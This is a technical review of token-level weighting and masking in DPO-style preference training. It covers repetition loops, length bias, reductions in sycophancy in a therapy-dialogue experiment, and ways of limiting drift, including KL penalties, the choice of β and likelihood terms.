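DPO's damage spread well beyond the situations in its training pairs. The DPO-trained model gave about 269 replies of 30 or more tokens, up from 47 after SFT, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. The TD-DPO model gave about 58.

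TD-DPO preserved fluency better than it preserved the rest of the model's behaviour. Its BERTScore fell almost as far as DPO's. If NLL is an average per token, a typical token in the reference replies became about 23% less likely under TD-DPO and 37% less likely under DPO. Some of this change may be harmless or even useful, since a good reply can differ from the reference.

Three clinicians also rated 50 conversations of 20 turns each, in which GPT-4o played the child. They gave TD-DPO the best overall score, and 3.27 out of 4 for keeping to ABA. The clinicians agreed fairly well on which models were better but less well on the exact scores. No children took part, and Lai and colleagues do not claim that the model is ready for clinical use.

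They also tried TD-DPO on a different sycophancy dataset, where the model has to accept a user's correct suggestion about a multiple-choice question and reject a wrong one. TD-DPO reached 73.46% accuracy and DPO 70.76%, a difference of about seven questions. The pairs in this dataset differ mainly in which option they pick, so there are fewer differences for token weighting to emphasize.

### Pairs without the minimal-edit instruction

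To test the pairs, Lai and colleagues made another training set with the same procedure but without the instruction to edit minimally. The similarity between the two answers in a pair dropped from 37% to 22%. Chosen answers grew to about 23 characters and rejected ones to about 15.

All eight preference methods that Lai and colleagues tested did worse on sycophancy without minimal edits. DPO fell from 86.81% to 84.07% and TD-DPO from 92.31% to 87.91%. The researchers write that TD-DPO benefited most from minimal edits, but in their figures it gained 4.40 points while CPO, another preference method, gained 4.95. The gains from minimal edits are consistent with the advice to change only what matters, but the two sets also differ in answer length, which could explain part of the improvement.

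Minimal edits did not reliably reduce repetition. They lowered R-4 from 0.45% to 0.33% for TD-DPO and from 1.82% to 0.87% for a method called SPPO, but raised it for four other methods. The largest increase, from 0.59% to 1.93%, was for OTPO, which weights tokens by how closely they match in meaning. Even without minimal edits, the TD-DPO model produced less repetition than the SFT model.

On the older test set, the models trained without minimal edits had a much higher NLL, for example 3.65 instead of 2.51 for TD-DPO. The gap was between 1.06 and 1.24 for seven quite different methods, and BERTScore hardly changed. A gap this uniform could come from a difference in how Lai and colleagues calculated the two sets of figures, so it needs checking before anyone relies on it as evidence that loosely matched pairs damage a model.

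### Other methods that score whole answers

If scoring whole answers were enough to cause loops, other methods that score whole answers should cause them too. Lai and colleagues tested several such methods on the same minimally edited pairs. The results below are for Qwen, and the last column comes from the older test set.

| Method | Not sycophantic | R-4 | Average tokens | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
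| ORPO | 70.33% | 0.50% | 9.45 | 2.27 |
| SimPO | 77.47% | 0.36% | 7.94 | 2.28 |
| CPO | 80.77% | 0.26% | 8.76 | 2.32 |
| SPPO | 84.62% | 0.87% | 9.80 | 2.41 |
| DPO | 86.81% | 4.13% | 17.76 | 2.71 |

None of the first four repeated more than the SFT model, at 0.98%. Sequence-level training as such therefore doesn't explain the loops.

The loss functions compared in *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) suggest some reasons. Unlike DPO, SimPO divides each answer's log-probability by its length. CPO, like DPO, does not, but it drops the reference model and adds a term that raises the chosen answer's likelihood. ORPO also trains on that likelihood and compares the two answers by their odds. A term of this kind raises the probability of every token in the chosen answer, including EOS and the tokens it shares with the rejected answer.

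These methods also reduced sycophancy less than DPO did on Qwen, so they may have caused less repetition only because they changed the model less. The NLL column roughly measures how much each method changed the model, and the values for ORPO, SimPO and CPO are very close to the SFT model's 2.25.

Distance can't be the full explanation, though. SPPO came from work on self-play, but Lai and colleagues used only its loss function. It succeeded in just four fewer cases than DPO, with about a fifth of the repetition. TD-DPO moved further than SPPO but repeated less. OTPO moved furthest of all, to an NLL of 3.55, with less than half of DPO's repetition. SimPO and CPO aren't inherently weaker than DPO, since they reduced sycophancy more than it did on Llama and Yi. There are no repetition figures for those models, so it is unclear whether they did so without causing repetition.

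The comparison also depends on settings. For fairness, Lai and colleagues gave every method the same learning rate and a β of 0.08. But β means something different in each loss, and Meng and colleagues recommend 2.0 to 2.5 for SimPO. They also found that every method of this type, including DPO, needs its own tuning. A DPO run with a larger β or fewer updates might have kept most of the gain in sycophancy with far fewer loops. Plotting repetition against sycophancy for each method over several settings would be much more informative than one point per method.

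### Length as a rival cause

The chosen answers in this experiment were on average about a quarter longer than the rejected ones, so DPO may have taught the model to write more. Its outputs nearly doubled in length, and a model that has learned not to stop may start repeating itself. If that is what happened, shared tokens had little to do with the repetition.

There is good evidence that DPO is sensitive to length. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, point out that a longer chosen answer can build up a higher score because it has more tokens, whatever its quality. When they trained a 13-billion-parameter model with DPO, its average output grew from 262 to 372 tokens. DPO doesn't always lengthen output, though. A Llama model that had already been through preference training stayed at about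 420 tokens.

*Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) links the problem to answers outside the training data. The scores implied by DPO had little or no correlation with length on answers like those in the dataset, but length explained 30–46% of the variation in scores on answers that the trained models wrote. That could explain how a modest difference in length between training answers leads to much longer outputs. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) treats this length bias as a structural weakness of objectives like DPO.

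There is less evidence linking length to loops. Meng and colleagues removed the division by length from SimPO and got long, repetitive outputs. One model's win rate on a length-corrected chat benchmark fell from 21.5% to 11.9%. This is direct evidence that a sum over tokens can produce repetition, but they also found that DPO's reference model offsets part of the bias toward length. The rank correlation between answer length and average log-likelihood was 0.82 for SimPO without the division, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for ordinary SimPO.

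Lu and colleagues split a preference dataset into pairs whose chosen answer was longer than the rejected one and pairs whose chosen answer was shorter, then used DPO to train a separate model on 27,000 pairs of each kind. The model trained on shorter chosen answers collapsed. It averaged 40.59 over five benchmarks, compared with 50.99 for the other model, and its score for following instructions fell from 37.17 before training to 6.00.

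Lu and colleagues then trained on the same short-answer pairs with their own method, SamPO, which samples the same number of tokens from both answers before computing the margin. The average recovered to 49.73. Length imbalance can evidently do serious harm, but the worst harm came from the opposite imbalance to that in the therapy pairs, where the chosen answers were longer. The benchmarks didn't measure repetition, so longer chosen answers could still cause loops.

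In the therapy experiment, SimPO's result supports the length explanation, but CPO's counts against it. CPO adds up log-probabilities without dividing by length, yet the model trained with it repeated itself least of all. CPO's likelihood term may have protected the model from repetition.

### Comparing five ways to weight the tokens

Lai and colleagues also trained versions of TD-DPO that weight the tokens differently. "Chosen-only" applies the weights of 2 and 0.5 to the chosen answer instead of the rejected one. "Symmetric" applies them to both. "Full masking" sets the weight of shared tokens to zero in both answers.

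The net effect on an opening shared by both answers follows from these weights, though Lai and colleagues don't calculate it. In plain DPO, the two answers' terms for the opening cancel exactly, as Fodeh and colleagues derived. When the weights are unequal, the terms leave a remainder equal to the chosen answer's weight minus the rejected answer's. The opening becomes more likely if this remainder is positive and less likely if it is negative.

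A similar calculation estimates the length balance. Suppose the chosen answer has 16 characters, the rejected one has 13, and they share 5. Adding up the weights on each side shows how heavily the chosen answer counts relative to the rejected one. For full masking, this assumes that the tokens that differ between the two answers all have equal weights.

| Version | Shared weight, chosen / rejected | Net weight on opening | Chosen total ÷ rejected total | R-4 | R-4, older test set |
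|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected-only (TD-DPO) | 1 / 0.5 | +0.5 | 0.9 | 0.33% | 0.94% |
| Full masking | 0 / 0 | 0 | 1.4 | 0.45% | 1.21% |
| Symmetric | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0 | 1.3 | 1.41% | 1.87% |
| Plain DPO | 1 / 1 | 0 | 1.2 | 4.13% | 4.34% |
| Chosen-only | 0.5 / 1 | −0.5 | 1.9 | 5.28% | 2.94% |

On the sycophancy test, the version that pushes the opening up produced the least repetition, and the version that pushes it down produced the most. Lai and colleagues attribute the chosen-only result to too much upward pressure on text that was already sound. But chosen-only halves the upward pressure on shared tokens and leaves the downward pressure at full strength, so the opposite explanation fits the weights better.

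The net weight on the opening leaves much of the difference in repetition unexplained. Three versions have a net weight of zero, yet their R-4 ranges from 0.45% to 4.13%. On the older test set, chosen-only repeated less than plain DPO. SimPO produced almost no repetition, even though its division by length gives the opening a negative net weight when the chosen answer is longer. The explanation also doesn't apply to pairs that differ from the first word, because they have no shared opening.

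Among the three versions with zero net weight, repetition rises on both test sets as the weight on shared tokens increases from 0 to 0.5 to 1. One would expect this if the damage came from shared tokens after the first divergence, where a larger weight leaves a larger remainder. Length balance can't explain the pattern, because the ratio is slightly lower for plain DPO than for the other two. Length balance does fit the two extremes of the table, where TD-DPO has the lowest ratio and chosen-only the highest.

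The comparison between full masking and plain DPO is the most useful of these for identifying the cause. Taking shared tokens out of the objective removed nearly all of DPO's extra repetition and left sycophancy about the same, at 87.91% compared with 86.81%. Lai and colleagues stress instead that full masking did worse than TD-DPO, and conclude that shared tokens act as anchors that steady training. The gap in sycophancy between those two methods, eight cases out of 182, gives that conclusion some support, but the gap in R-4 is smaller than the effect of a single looping answer.

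Even this comparison doesn't show that shared words matter, because EOS ends both answers and may count as a shared token. If it does, the net weights in the table also apply roughly to EOS. TD-DPO would then encourage the model to stop, chosen-only would discourage it, and full masking would leave EOS out of the objective. The loops could come from that one token, and drift on the other shared tokens could be harmless. Researchers could test this by running plain DPO with only EOS masked, and again with every shared token masked except EOS.

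## Weighting or masking individual tokens

Llama 3's header tokens mark who is speaking at the start of a message, and its termination tokens mark where the message ends. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that including these special tokens in the DPO loss could make the model repeat itself at the end of an answer or stop abruptly. Meta's researchers therefore masked them, leaving them out of the loss for both the chosen and the rejected answer.

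They hypothesized that tokens common to both answers create conflicting goals, because DPO tries to make the same token both more and less likely. They published no comparison of training with and without the mask. They also added a likelihood term on the chosen answers, which could account for some of the improvement.

The gradient derivation supports the hypothesis for termination tokens, but not for a header that starts both answers, because its terms cancel. The derivation may also explain why one cause could produce two opposite failures. Suppose the model's probability of stopping is 0.9 after the chosen answer and 0.6 after the rejected one. In Yuan and colleagues' simplified model, the downward push is stronger, so the model becomes less likely to stop. If the probabilities are reversed, the upward push is stronger, and the model may stop too early.

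Later methods apply the same idea to ordinary words. Let $a_t$ be the change in a token's log-probability relative to the reference model. Most of these methods replace DPO's margin with

$$m = \sum_{t} w_t^w\, a_t^w - \sum_{t} w_t^l\, a_t^l$$

where $w_t^w$ and $w_t^l$ are weights for the tokens of the chosen and rejected answers. DPO sets all of them to 1, and a mask sets some of them to 0.

### Masking the most common tokens

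*Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization*, from September 2026, chooses tokens by frequency alone. The researchers count how often each token type, or vocabulary entry, occurs in the answers of the first 4,000 training pairs. If $f(v)$ is the share of all answer tokens that are of type $v$, the weight is

$$w(v) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } f(v) \le 0.002 \\ 0 & \text{if } f(v) > 0.002 \end{cases}$$

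The model still reads the masked tokens, so they affect its predictions for later tokens. The method takes almost no extra compute, since it needs only one count of the data and no extra model.

In Anthropic's dialogue dataset, 69 token types made up 55.1% of all response tokens and 85.9% of the shared token mass. The researchers calculated this mass by taking the smaller of a token type's two counts in each pair of answers. If "the" appears five times in one answer and three times in the other, three occurrences count as shared, wherever they appear.

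The overlap was much smaller in UltraFeedback, the source of the prompts for the main experiments. About 50 token types covered 36–41% of response tokens and 47–52% of the shared mass, depending on the tokenizer. A frequency mask therefore leaves about half of the shared tokens in the objective. It mostly removes function words, punctuation, line breaks and formatting marks. The full lists also include an end token for each of the three tokenizers, so the method partly repeats what Meta's researchers did.

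The researchers tested how much common tokens help show which answer is better by giving a reward model edited versions of the dialogue answers. The model agreed with human raters 67.8% of the time on complete answers, 51.7% (close to chance) when only the common tokens remained, and 61.4% when only the other tokens remained. Deleting the same number of tokens at random gave 56.7% agreement. Common tokens evidently carry less of the preference signal, although deleting words also makes an answer incoherent, which could affect the reward model in other ways.

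The researchers trained two models on answers the models had generated, using a reward model to pick the best and worst of five. The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat benchmark with an AI judge.

| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 49.72% | 50.43% |
| SparsePO (learned mask) | 51.10% | 51.40% |
| Frequency mask | 52.78% | 53.06% |

The frequency mask also beat DPO on two other chat benchmarks, but the tests of why it works are weaker. Masking 50 random token types gave 50.18% on Llama, about the same as DPO. But most types in a vocabulary of over 100,000 are rare, so masking 50 at random removes hardly any text. A better control would remove as many tokens as the frequency mask does. The researchers built random masks that do this to analyse the data, but reported no training runs with them.

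The results also vary strangely with the masking threshold. On Llama, masking the 25 or so most common token types gave 48.15% and masking about 100 gave 42.70%, both worse than DPO with no masking. If masking common tokens helps in general, masking 25 types should give a result between those of DPO and masking 50. The good result at 50 may therefore depend on a narrow choice of threshold or on variation between training runs.

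### Weights from gradients

A word can be harmless in one place and wrong in another, but a frequency mask treats both uses alike. Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026), in *GAW-PO*, instead estimate how pushing down each rejected token would affect the chosen answer. They compute the gradient $g_t$ of the token's log-probability and compare it with two directions. The first, $g_{\text{pair}}$, would make the chosen answer in the same pair more likely. The second, $g_{\text{global}}$, is the average of these directions over the whole dataset. The token's score is the larger of the two inner products:

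$$s_t = \max\left(g_t \cdot g_{\text{pair}},\; g_t \cdot g_{\text{global}}\right)$$

A high score means that making this token less likely would probably make good text less likely too, so the token should receive a lower weight. The weight is

$$w_t^l = \sigma\left(-\frac{s_t}{\max_j |s_j|}\right)$$

where the maximum covers all tokens of the same rejected answer. Tokens in the chosen answer keep a weight of 1.

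In one of their examples, a chemistry answer uses "acid" correctly in one line and incorrectly in another. The correct use has a low weight and the incorrect use has a high one. Weights also tend to be highest where an error begins and lower on the tokens that complete it.

The division keeps the number inside $\sigma$ between −1 and 1, so the weights must lie between 0.27 and 0.73. They averaged 0.489, so GAW-PO roughly halves the total push against rejected answers in addition to redistributing it. It also gives every token in a shared opening a net weight of at least +0.27, so training makes that text more likely.

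Computing the weights takes a lot of GPU time. For about 209,000 pairs and a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, it took about 63 GPU-hours, compared with 40 for one training run. Dutulescu and colleagues kept it that low by measuring gradients on a small set of added parameters instead of the full model. Developers can reuse the weights for later runs on the same data, but the weights stay fixed while the model changes.

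In the main comparison, the average score over 11 benchmarks in mathematics, reasoning, coding and question answering was 39.86 after SFT, 41.02 after DPO and 41.99 after GAW-PO. DPO scored above the SFT model on all 11, so it caused no general loss of ability that token weights could have prevented. The comparison between DPO and GAW-PO is unfair because GAW-PO used five times the learning rate.

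Dutulescu and colleagues compared DPO and GAW-PO at the same learning rate while varying β from 0.2 down to 0.002. At the higher values, they performed similarly. DPO did best at 0.02 and got much worse below that, losing almost all of its performance at 0.002. GAW-PO had its best average at 0.002, and it was higher than DPO's at any setting. This result is much stronger evidence for GAW-PO than the main comparison is.

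They then tested whether it mattered which tokens were chosen, or only that the push against rejected answers was weaker. The table compares three ways to weight the rejected answer's tokens, all with β at 0.002. HumanEval+ is a coding benchmark.

| Weights on rejected tokens | Average of 11 benchmarks | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 39.86 | 68.84 |
| Random, between 0 and 1 | 44.46 | 53.88 |
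| 0.489 for every token | 45.73 | 62.40 |
| GAW-PO | 47.82 | 75.35 |

The uniform weight is the same correction Yang and colleagues proposed, with $f = 0.489$. It prevented most of DPO's collapse without identifying particular tokens. GAW-PO added about 2 points to the average and kept coding performance above the SFT model's, while the two simpler controls lowered it.

More than half of GAW-PO's advantage over uniform weights comes from HumanEval+, and that score varied widely even among versions of GAW-PO. It fell to 63.01 when Dutulescu and colleagues replaced the global direction with two directions from clusters of similar answers, but was 75.63 with four clusters. The benefit of choosing tokens by their gradients therefore needs testing on other models and datasets.

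### Learned masks and other sources of weights

Christopoulou and colleagues (2024), in *SparsePO*, train the mask together with the model. A small added component reads the network's internal activations at each position and produces a weight. For a single layer with activations $h_t$, it has the form

$$w_t = \max(0,\; u \cdot h_t + b)$$

where training adjusts $u$ and $b$. Any negative value becomes zero, which makes the mask sparse. SparsePO can learn one mask for the preference signal and another for a penalty on moving away from the reference model, so a token can matter for one and not the other. The extra cost is modest, but a learned mask is harder to predict than a fixed rule. In the AlpacaEval comparison above, SparsePO beat DPO by about 1 point on each model. Christopoulou and colleagues also report gains of up to 2 percentage points on reasoning tasks over other preference methods.

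*ConfPO* (Yoon and colleagues, 2025) trains only on tokens whose probability under the model is below the average for the answer. Training computes these probabilities anyway, so the rule adds almost no computation. High-probability tokens already have small gradients, so leaving them out may change the update less than the number of masked tokens suggests. Yoon and colleagues report better results than training on all tokens, mainly on chat benchmarks.

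Importance sampling, as in TIS-DPO (Liu and colleagues, 2025), takes weights from two extra models, one that favours good answers and one that favours bad ones. A token's weight depends on how much more likely the first model considers it:

$$w_t \propto \exp\left(\pm\log\frac{\pi_{+}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{-}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right)$$

The sign is positive for the chosen answer and negative for the rejected one. The method limits the log-ratio to between −0.5 and 1.5, so before any rescaling, a chosen token can have a weight between about 0.6 and 4.5, and a rejected one between about 0.2 and 1.6. Developers can create the two models with different prompts or by training them separately, which takes considerably more compute. Dutulescu and colleagues trained them with DPO and reversed DPO, and TIS-DPO then averaged 41.34 on their benchmarks, only 0.32 points above ordinary DPO.

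OTPO uses optimal transport, a mathematical method for finding the best overall match between two sets, to match the tokens of the two answers by their internal representations. It gives more weight to tokens with a close counterpart, which is nearly the opposite of masking shared tokens. In the therapy experiment, OTPO produced more repetition when the paired answers had more text in common. This would be expected if weight on shared text contributes to loops.

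Another method, AAO, gives less weight to tokens that have a close match in the other answer. It compares tokens without their context, so it can reduce the penalty on a wrong number in the rejected answer if the same number appears anywhere in the chosen one. In Dutulescu and colleagues' comparison, AAO averaged 40.52, below DPO's 41.02. They fixed two thresholds that AAO normally learns, which may have lowered its score. Even so, the result suggests that reducing the weight of matching tokens does not reliably improve a model.

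### A barrier for uncertain tokens

A mask can stop the preference loss from directly lowering a correct token's probability, but it can't raise a probability that is already too low. For that reason, Fodeh and colleagues keep the ordinary DPO loss and add a barrier, a term that trains the model on correct tokens it is unsure of. A token in the chosen answer counts as uncertain if its current probability is below a threshold $\tau$. If $U$ is the set of these tokens and $n$ is their number, the full loss is

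$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TAB-PO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \frac{\lambda}{\max(1, n)}\sum_{t \in U} -\log \pi_\theta(y_t^w \mid x, y_{<t}^w)$$

The threshold is normally 0.87 and the strength $\lambda$ is 0.5. The barrier pushes up a correct token's probability only while it is below the threshold. It also acts on uncertain tokens in an opening that both responses share, where plain DPO provides no direct signal. The method needs no extra model, because training already computes the probabilities.

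TAB-PO raised F1 scores over SFT by an average of 3.84 points on the patient messages in PV Miner and 5.77 points on the scientific text in SciERC. It beat the best competing preference method in 39 of 42 comparisons. The choice of threshold strongly affected the results for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on PV Miner.

| Threshold $\tau$ | F1, main labels | F1, detailed labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO, no barrier | 74.80 | 70.68 |
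| 0.25 | 61.58 | 48.58 |
| 0.50 | 78.50 | 76.45 |
| 0.87 | 80.49 | 78.08 |
| 0.95 | 80.31 | 77.90 |

On SciERC, lowering the threshold from 0.87 to 0.25 reduced scores by an average of 4.29 points. Fodeh and colleagues conclude that the barrier has to cover the right uncertain tokens. But on PV Miner, a threshold of 0.25 did far worse than no barrier, so too little coverage can't be the whole explanation.

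The division by $n$ may be responsible. It keeps the barrier's total weight the same however few tokens are uncertain. If ten tokens are uncertain, each gets a weight of 0.05, but if only one is, it gets 0.5. With Fodeh and colleagues' setting of β, DPO gives each token a weight of 0.25 at the first step. A low threshold could therefore concentrate a strong push on one or two very unlikely tokens. They could test this by dividing by the length of the answer instead.

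It is also unclear how much the token selection adds to ordinary supervised training. Raising $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 2 improved all three PV Miner scores, by 1.06 to 2.73 points, which suggests the model still benefited from more training on correct answers. None of the competing methods was plain DPO with a likelihood term on every token of the chosen answer, which would show whether selecting uncertain tokens is better than training on all of them.

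### Correcting a single position

*TLPO* (Choo, Lee and colleagues, April 2026) trains on individual tokens rather than comparing whole answers. It studies language confusion, in which a model slips into the wrong language, such as a few Ukrainian words in a Korean answer. This kind of error suits token-level training because it has a clear starting point.

The model writes an answer, and a program looks for the first token in the wrong language. If there is none, training skips the answer. Otherwise, the program takes the 16 most likely tokens at that position and has the model continue each one for three more tokens to check whether the text is in the right language. Training then shifts probability from the tokens that fail this check to those that pass.

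Let $p_i$ be a candidate's probability and $R_i$ its reward, here 1 for the right language and 0 for the wrong one. The size and direction of the push on each candidate depend on its advantage,

$$A_i = \frac{p_i (R_i - \mu)}{\sum_j |p_j (R_j - \mu)|}$$

where $\mu$ is the average reward, weighted by probability. Suppose a wrong-language token has probability 0.5 and two good alternatives have 0.3 and 0.1. Their advantages are −0.5, +0.375 and +0.125. The better of the two alternatives thus gets three times the upward push of the other, in line with their original probabilities. TLPO also limits the size of each update and adds a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

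All candidates follow the same text, so there is no shared ending and no leftover from tokens with different prefixes. The update can still change other predictions through the model's shared weights. In tests, it also made wrong-language tokens outside the 16 candidates less likely, which was a benefit here.

Choo and colleagues trained each of four models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, in Chinese, Arabic, Korean and Japanese. The table shows the average share of answers with no words in the wrong language and the average accuracy on ten tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and following instructions. The strict version of the first measure also counts English words as errors.

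| Training | Correct language | Accuracy | Correct language, strict | Accuracy, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 96.68% | 58.35% | 63.27% | 58.24% |
| SFT | 99.14% | 50.71% | 47.20% | 50.71% |
| DPO | 98.31% | 55.94% | 72.73% | 54.60% |
| ORPO | 97.27% | 55.12% | 69.75% | 54.61% |
| TLPO | 99.19% | 58.08% | 77.59% | 56.17% |

In the ordinary version, TLPO corrected more language errors than DPO and lost about a ninth as much accuracy. DPO, ORPO and TLPO all lost more accuracy in the strict version, perhaps because the models rely on English words for much of their knowledge and reasoning. TLPO lost about 2 points in that version, so training at single positions does not fully protect other abilities.

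TLPO's advantage over DPO also varied between models. On Llama 3.1 8B, the two methods had the same average accuracy in the ordinary version, 55.95%. For Arabic, TLPO scored 53.53% and DPO 55.77%. The model's accuracy on mathematics problems that it had to solve in Arabic fell from 74.86% to 65.18% with TLPO and to 73.04% with DPO.

The number of candidates also affected accuracy. In a test with Llama in Korean, training with four candidates lowered accuracy by 4.4 points from the starting model, compared with a drop of less than 1 point with 16 or more. Pushing probability towards only a few alternatives may distort the model's predictions, even when training applies to just one position.

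Choo and colleagues attribute the damage from DPO to its scoring of whole answers, but DPO and TLPO also differed in other ways in their experiment. For DPO, they sampled 16 answers to each prompt and paired one in the right language with one that had a language error. The two answers can differ in many ways unrelated to language. TLPO uses fresh answers during training and skips those without an error, so the model may simply receive fewer harmful updates. DPO on pairs that differ only in the wrong-language words would be a fairer comparison.

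TLPO took 6 to 10 hours on eight H100 GPUs for each model and language. It also needs a reliable way to find errors. Choo and colleagues' program made only 9 false detections in 10,937, but no simple program can find the exact token that makes an answer unhelpful or unkind.

### What the methods cost and what researchers tested

Many of these methods improved the scores their developers chose, but those scores often say little about fluency or forgetting.

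| Method | Source of the token selection | Extra cost | Main tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3's mask | Fixed list of special tokens | None | Researchers' observations |
| Frequency mask | Token counts | One count of the data | Chat win rates, reward scores |
| GAW-PO | Gradients | 63 GPU-hours | 11 ability benchmarks |
| SparsePO | Learned from activations | Small trained component | Task quality, reasoning |
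| ConfPO | Model's confidence | Almost none | Chat win rates |
| TIS-DPO | Two contrasting models | Prompting or training both | Dialogue, summaries |
| TAB-PO | Model's confidence | Almost none | Accuracy of extracted facts |
| TLPO | Automatic error detector | Sampling during training | Language errors, ten ability tests |

The GAW-PO and TLPO papers have the most useful evidence on earlier abilities because they test the models on a broad set of tasks before and after training. The SparsePO paper's reasoning results mainly compare the method with other preference methods, and a model's win rate over DPO can rise even if both models have lost the same skill.

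The studies of the frequency mask, GAW-PO, TAB-PO and TLPO did not measure repetition. Lai and colleagues measured it for TD-DPO, but on a narrow task, and they did not report general abilities. A developer who wants to prevent both loops and forgetting therefore cannot rely on any one of these studies. Of these methods, GAW-PO has the best evidence for safe training with a very small β, and TLPO has the best evidence for errors that a program can locate. Neither result shows that ordinary DPO needs token weights when β is moderate.

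### Why masking does not always win

Masking beat plain DPO in both the frequency-mask study and the therapy experiment. In the therapy experiment, however, full masking did slightly worse than TD-DPO, which gives shared tokens less weight only in the rejected answer. The frequency-mask study didn't test any method like TD-DPO.

TD-DPO may have an advantage because its unequal weights act as mild supervised training on shared text. Masking removes the conflict over that text but does not reinforce fluent wording or a proper ending.

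Lowering the weights in both answers doesn't provide it either, and it leaves part of the conflict in place. In the frequency-mask study, giving common tokens smaller weights in both answers led to a win rate of 50.62%, compared with 53.06% for the full mask. Across the two studies, partial weights did better than a mask only when they applied to the rejected answer alone.

The two studies also mask different tokens. Lai and colleagues mask any stretch of text that both answers share, including rare words that may carry the meaning of a reply. The frequency mask removes common words, even those that appear in only one answer, and keeps rare words that both share. Masking may remove mostly noise from long, independently written answers, but it can remove much of the useful training signal from two short, similar replies.

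Researchers could separate these explanations by training on the same pairs in three ways: masking shared tokens in both answers, masking them only in the rejected answer, or masking them in both while adding a separate likelihood term on the chosen answer. If the last two worked equally well and better than the first, the benefit of down-weighting would come mainly from the added training to make good text more likely.

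## Keeping the model close to its starting point

Masks and token weights help only if we know which tokens need protection. Other methods limit how far the whole model moves from its starting point by adding a term to the loss, rearranging the stages of training, or restricting how the weights can change.

### The KL penalty and pretraining data

The reinforcement learning methods that came before DPO maximise

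$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}, \qquad D_{\text{KL}} = \sum_y p_y \log \frac{p_y}{q_y}$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score, $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the KL divergence, and $p_y$ and $q_y$ are the probabilities that the model in training and the reference model give to answer $y$. The divergence is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as they drift apart. Nobody can sum over all possible answers, so training estimates it from answers that the model writes along the way. These samples include whatever the model has recently become likely to write, even if nothing like it appears in the preference data.

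DPO comes from the same objective, but its loss contains only the two answers in each pair. The example below uses invented probabilities for a prompt with four possible answers.

| | Reference model | Trained model C | Trained model D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.04 |
| Rejected answer | 0.40 | 0.008 | 0.0004 |
| Another good answer | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Gibberish | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.77 |
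| Margin | 0 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| KL divergence | 0 | 0.52 | 3.25 |

Models C and D have the same margin, so DPO gives them the same loss, although D writes gibberish three times out of four. The KL divergence is about six times as large for D as for C. The reference model in DPO's loss therefore can't prevent both answers from losing probability. A KL penalty on the model's own samples would at least be large for a model like D, but computing it requires the model to generate answers throughout training.

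A KL penalty acts only on the prompts that preference training uses. *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning* (Fernando, Shen and colleagues, 2024) argues that the penalty can't prevent forgetting when the preference data differ from the supervised fine-tuning data.

OpenAI's researchers ran into a similar problem with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Ouyang and colleagues (2022) report in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that reinforcement learning lowered the model's scores on some public tests of reading comprehension and translation, despite a KL penalty. They added a term that rewards the model for predicting ordinary pretraining text:

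$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}} + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \text{pretraining}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(z)\big]$$

This reduced the losses more than a stronger KL penalty did, though some remained, and human raters liked the answers about as much as before. The method also requires pretraining data, which people who fine-tune another company's open model usually don't have.

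### The cost of a larger β

In DPO, the simplest way to keep the model near its starting point is to raise β. Yang, Jia and colleagues (2025) compared β values of 0.1 and 0.3 in *Weights-Rotated Preference Optimization for Large Language Models*. With the larger value, Mistral 7B's answers on AlpacaEval 2 were about 11% shorter, but its length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 fell from 9.7% to 8.1%. Llama 2 13B's win rate fell from 8.0% to 4.7%. They did not test older knowledge at the larger value, so it is unclear whether raising β helped preserve it.

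Setting β too low can also make a model's answers worse. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters at several values of β and had GPT-4 rate the answers. With plain DPO, a lower β let the model move further from the SFT model, and the ratings dropped once it had moved far enough. The best β is therefore between the extremes, and developers have to find it by experiment.

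### Adding a likelihood term

A more direct safeguard is to train the model on the chosen answer at the same time:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

Meta's researchers used a term of this kind for Llama 3, with a coefficient of 0.2. CPO and ORPO also include one, and both caused little repetition in the therapy experiment.

To see the effect, take a pair for which DPO lowers both answers. Let the chosen answer's gradient have length 1, the rejected answer's length 2, and their inner product be 1.5, as in one of the earlier examples. With β at 0.1, the factor in front of DPO's bracket is 0.05 at the first step, so the update is

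$$0.05\,(g_w - g_l) + \alpha\, g_w$$

The table shows the resulting changes in log-probability, per unit of step size.

| $\alpha$ | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain DPO) | −0.025 | −0.125 | +0.100 |
| 0.05 | +0.025 | −0.050 | +0.075 |
| 0.10 | +0.075 | +0.025 | +0.050 |
| 0.20 | +0.175 | +0.175 | 0 |

A small coefficient makes the chosen answer's probability rise instead of fall, while the rejected answer's probability still falls. At 0.10 both probabilities rise, because the answers are similar and training on one also makes the other more likely. At 0.20 the margin between them stops growing, so the model learns nothing about which answer is better.

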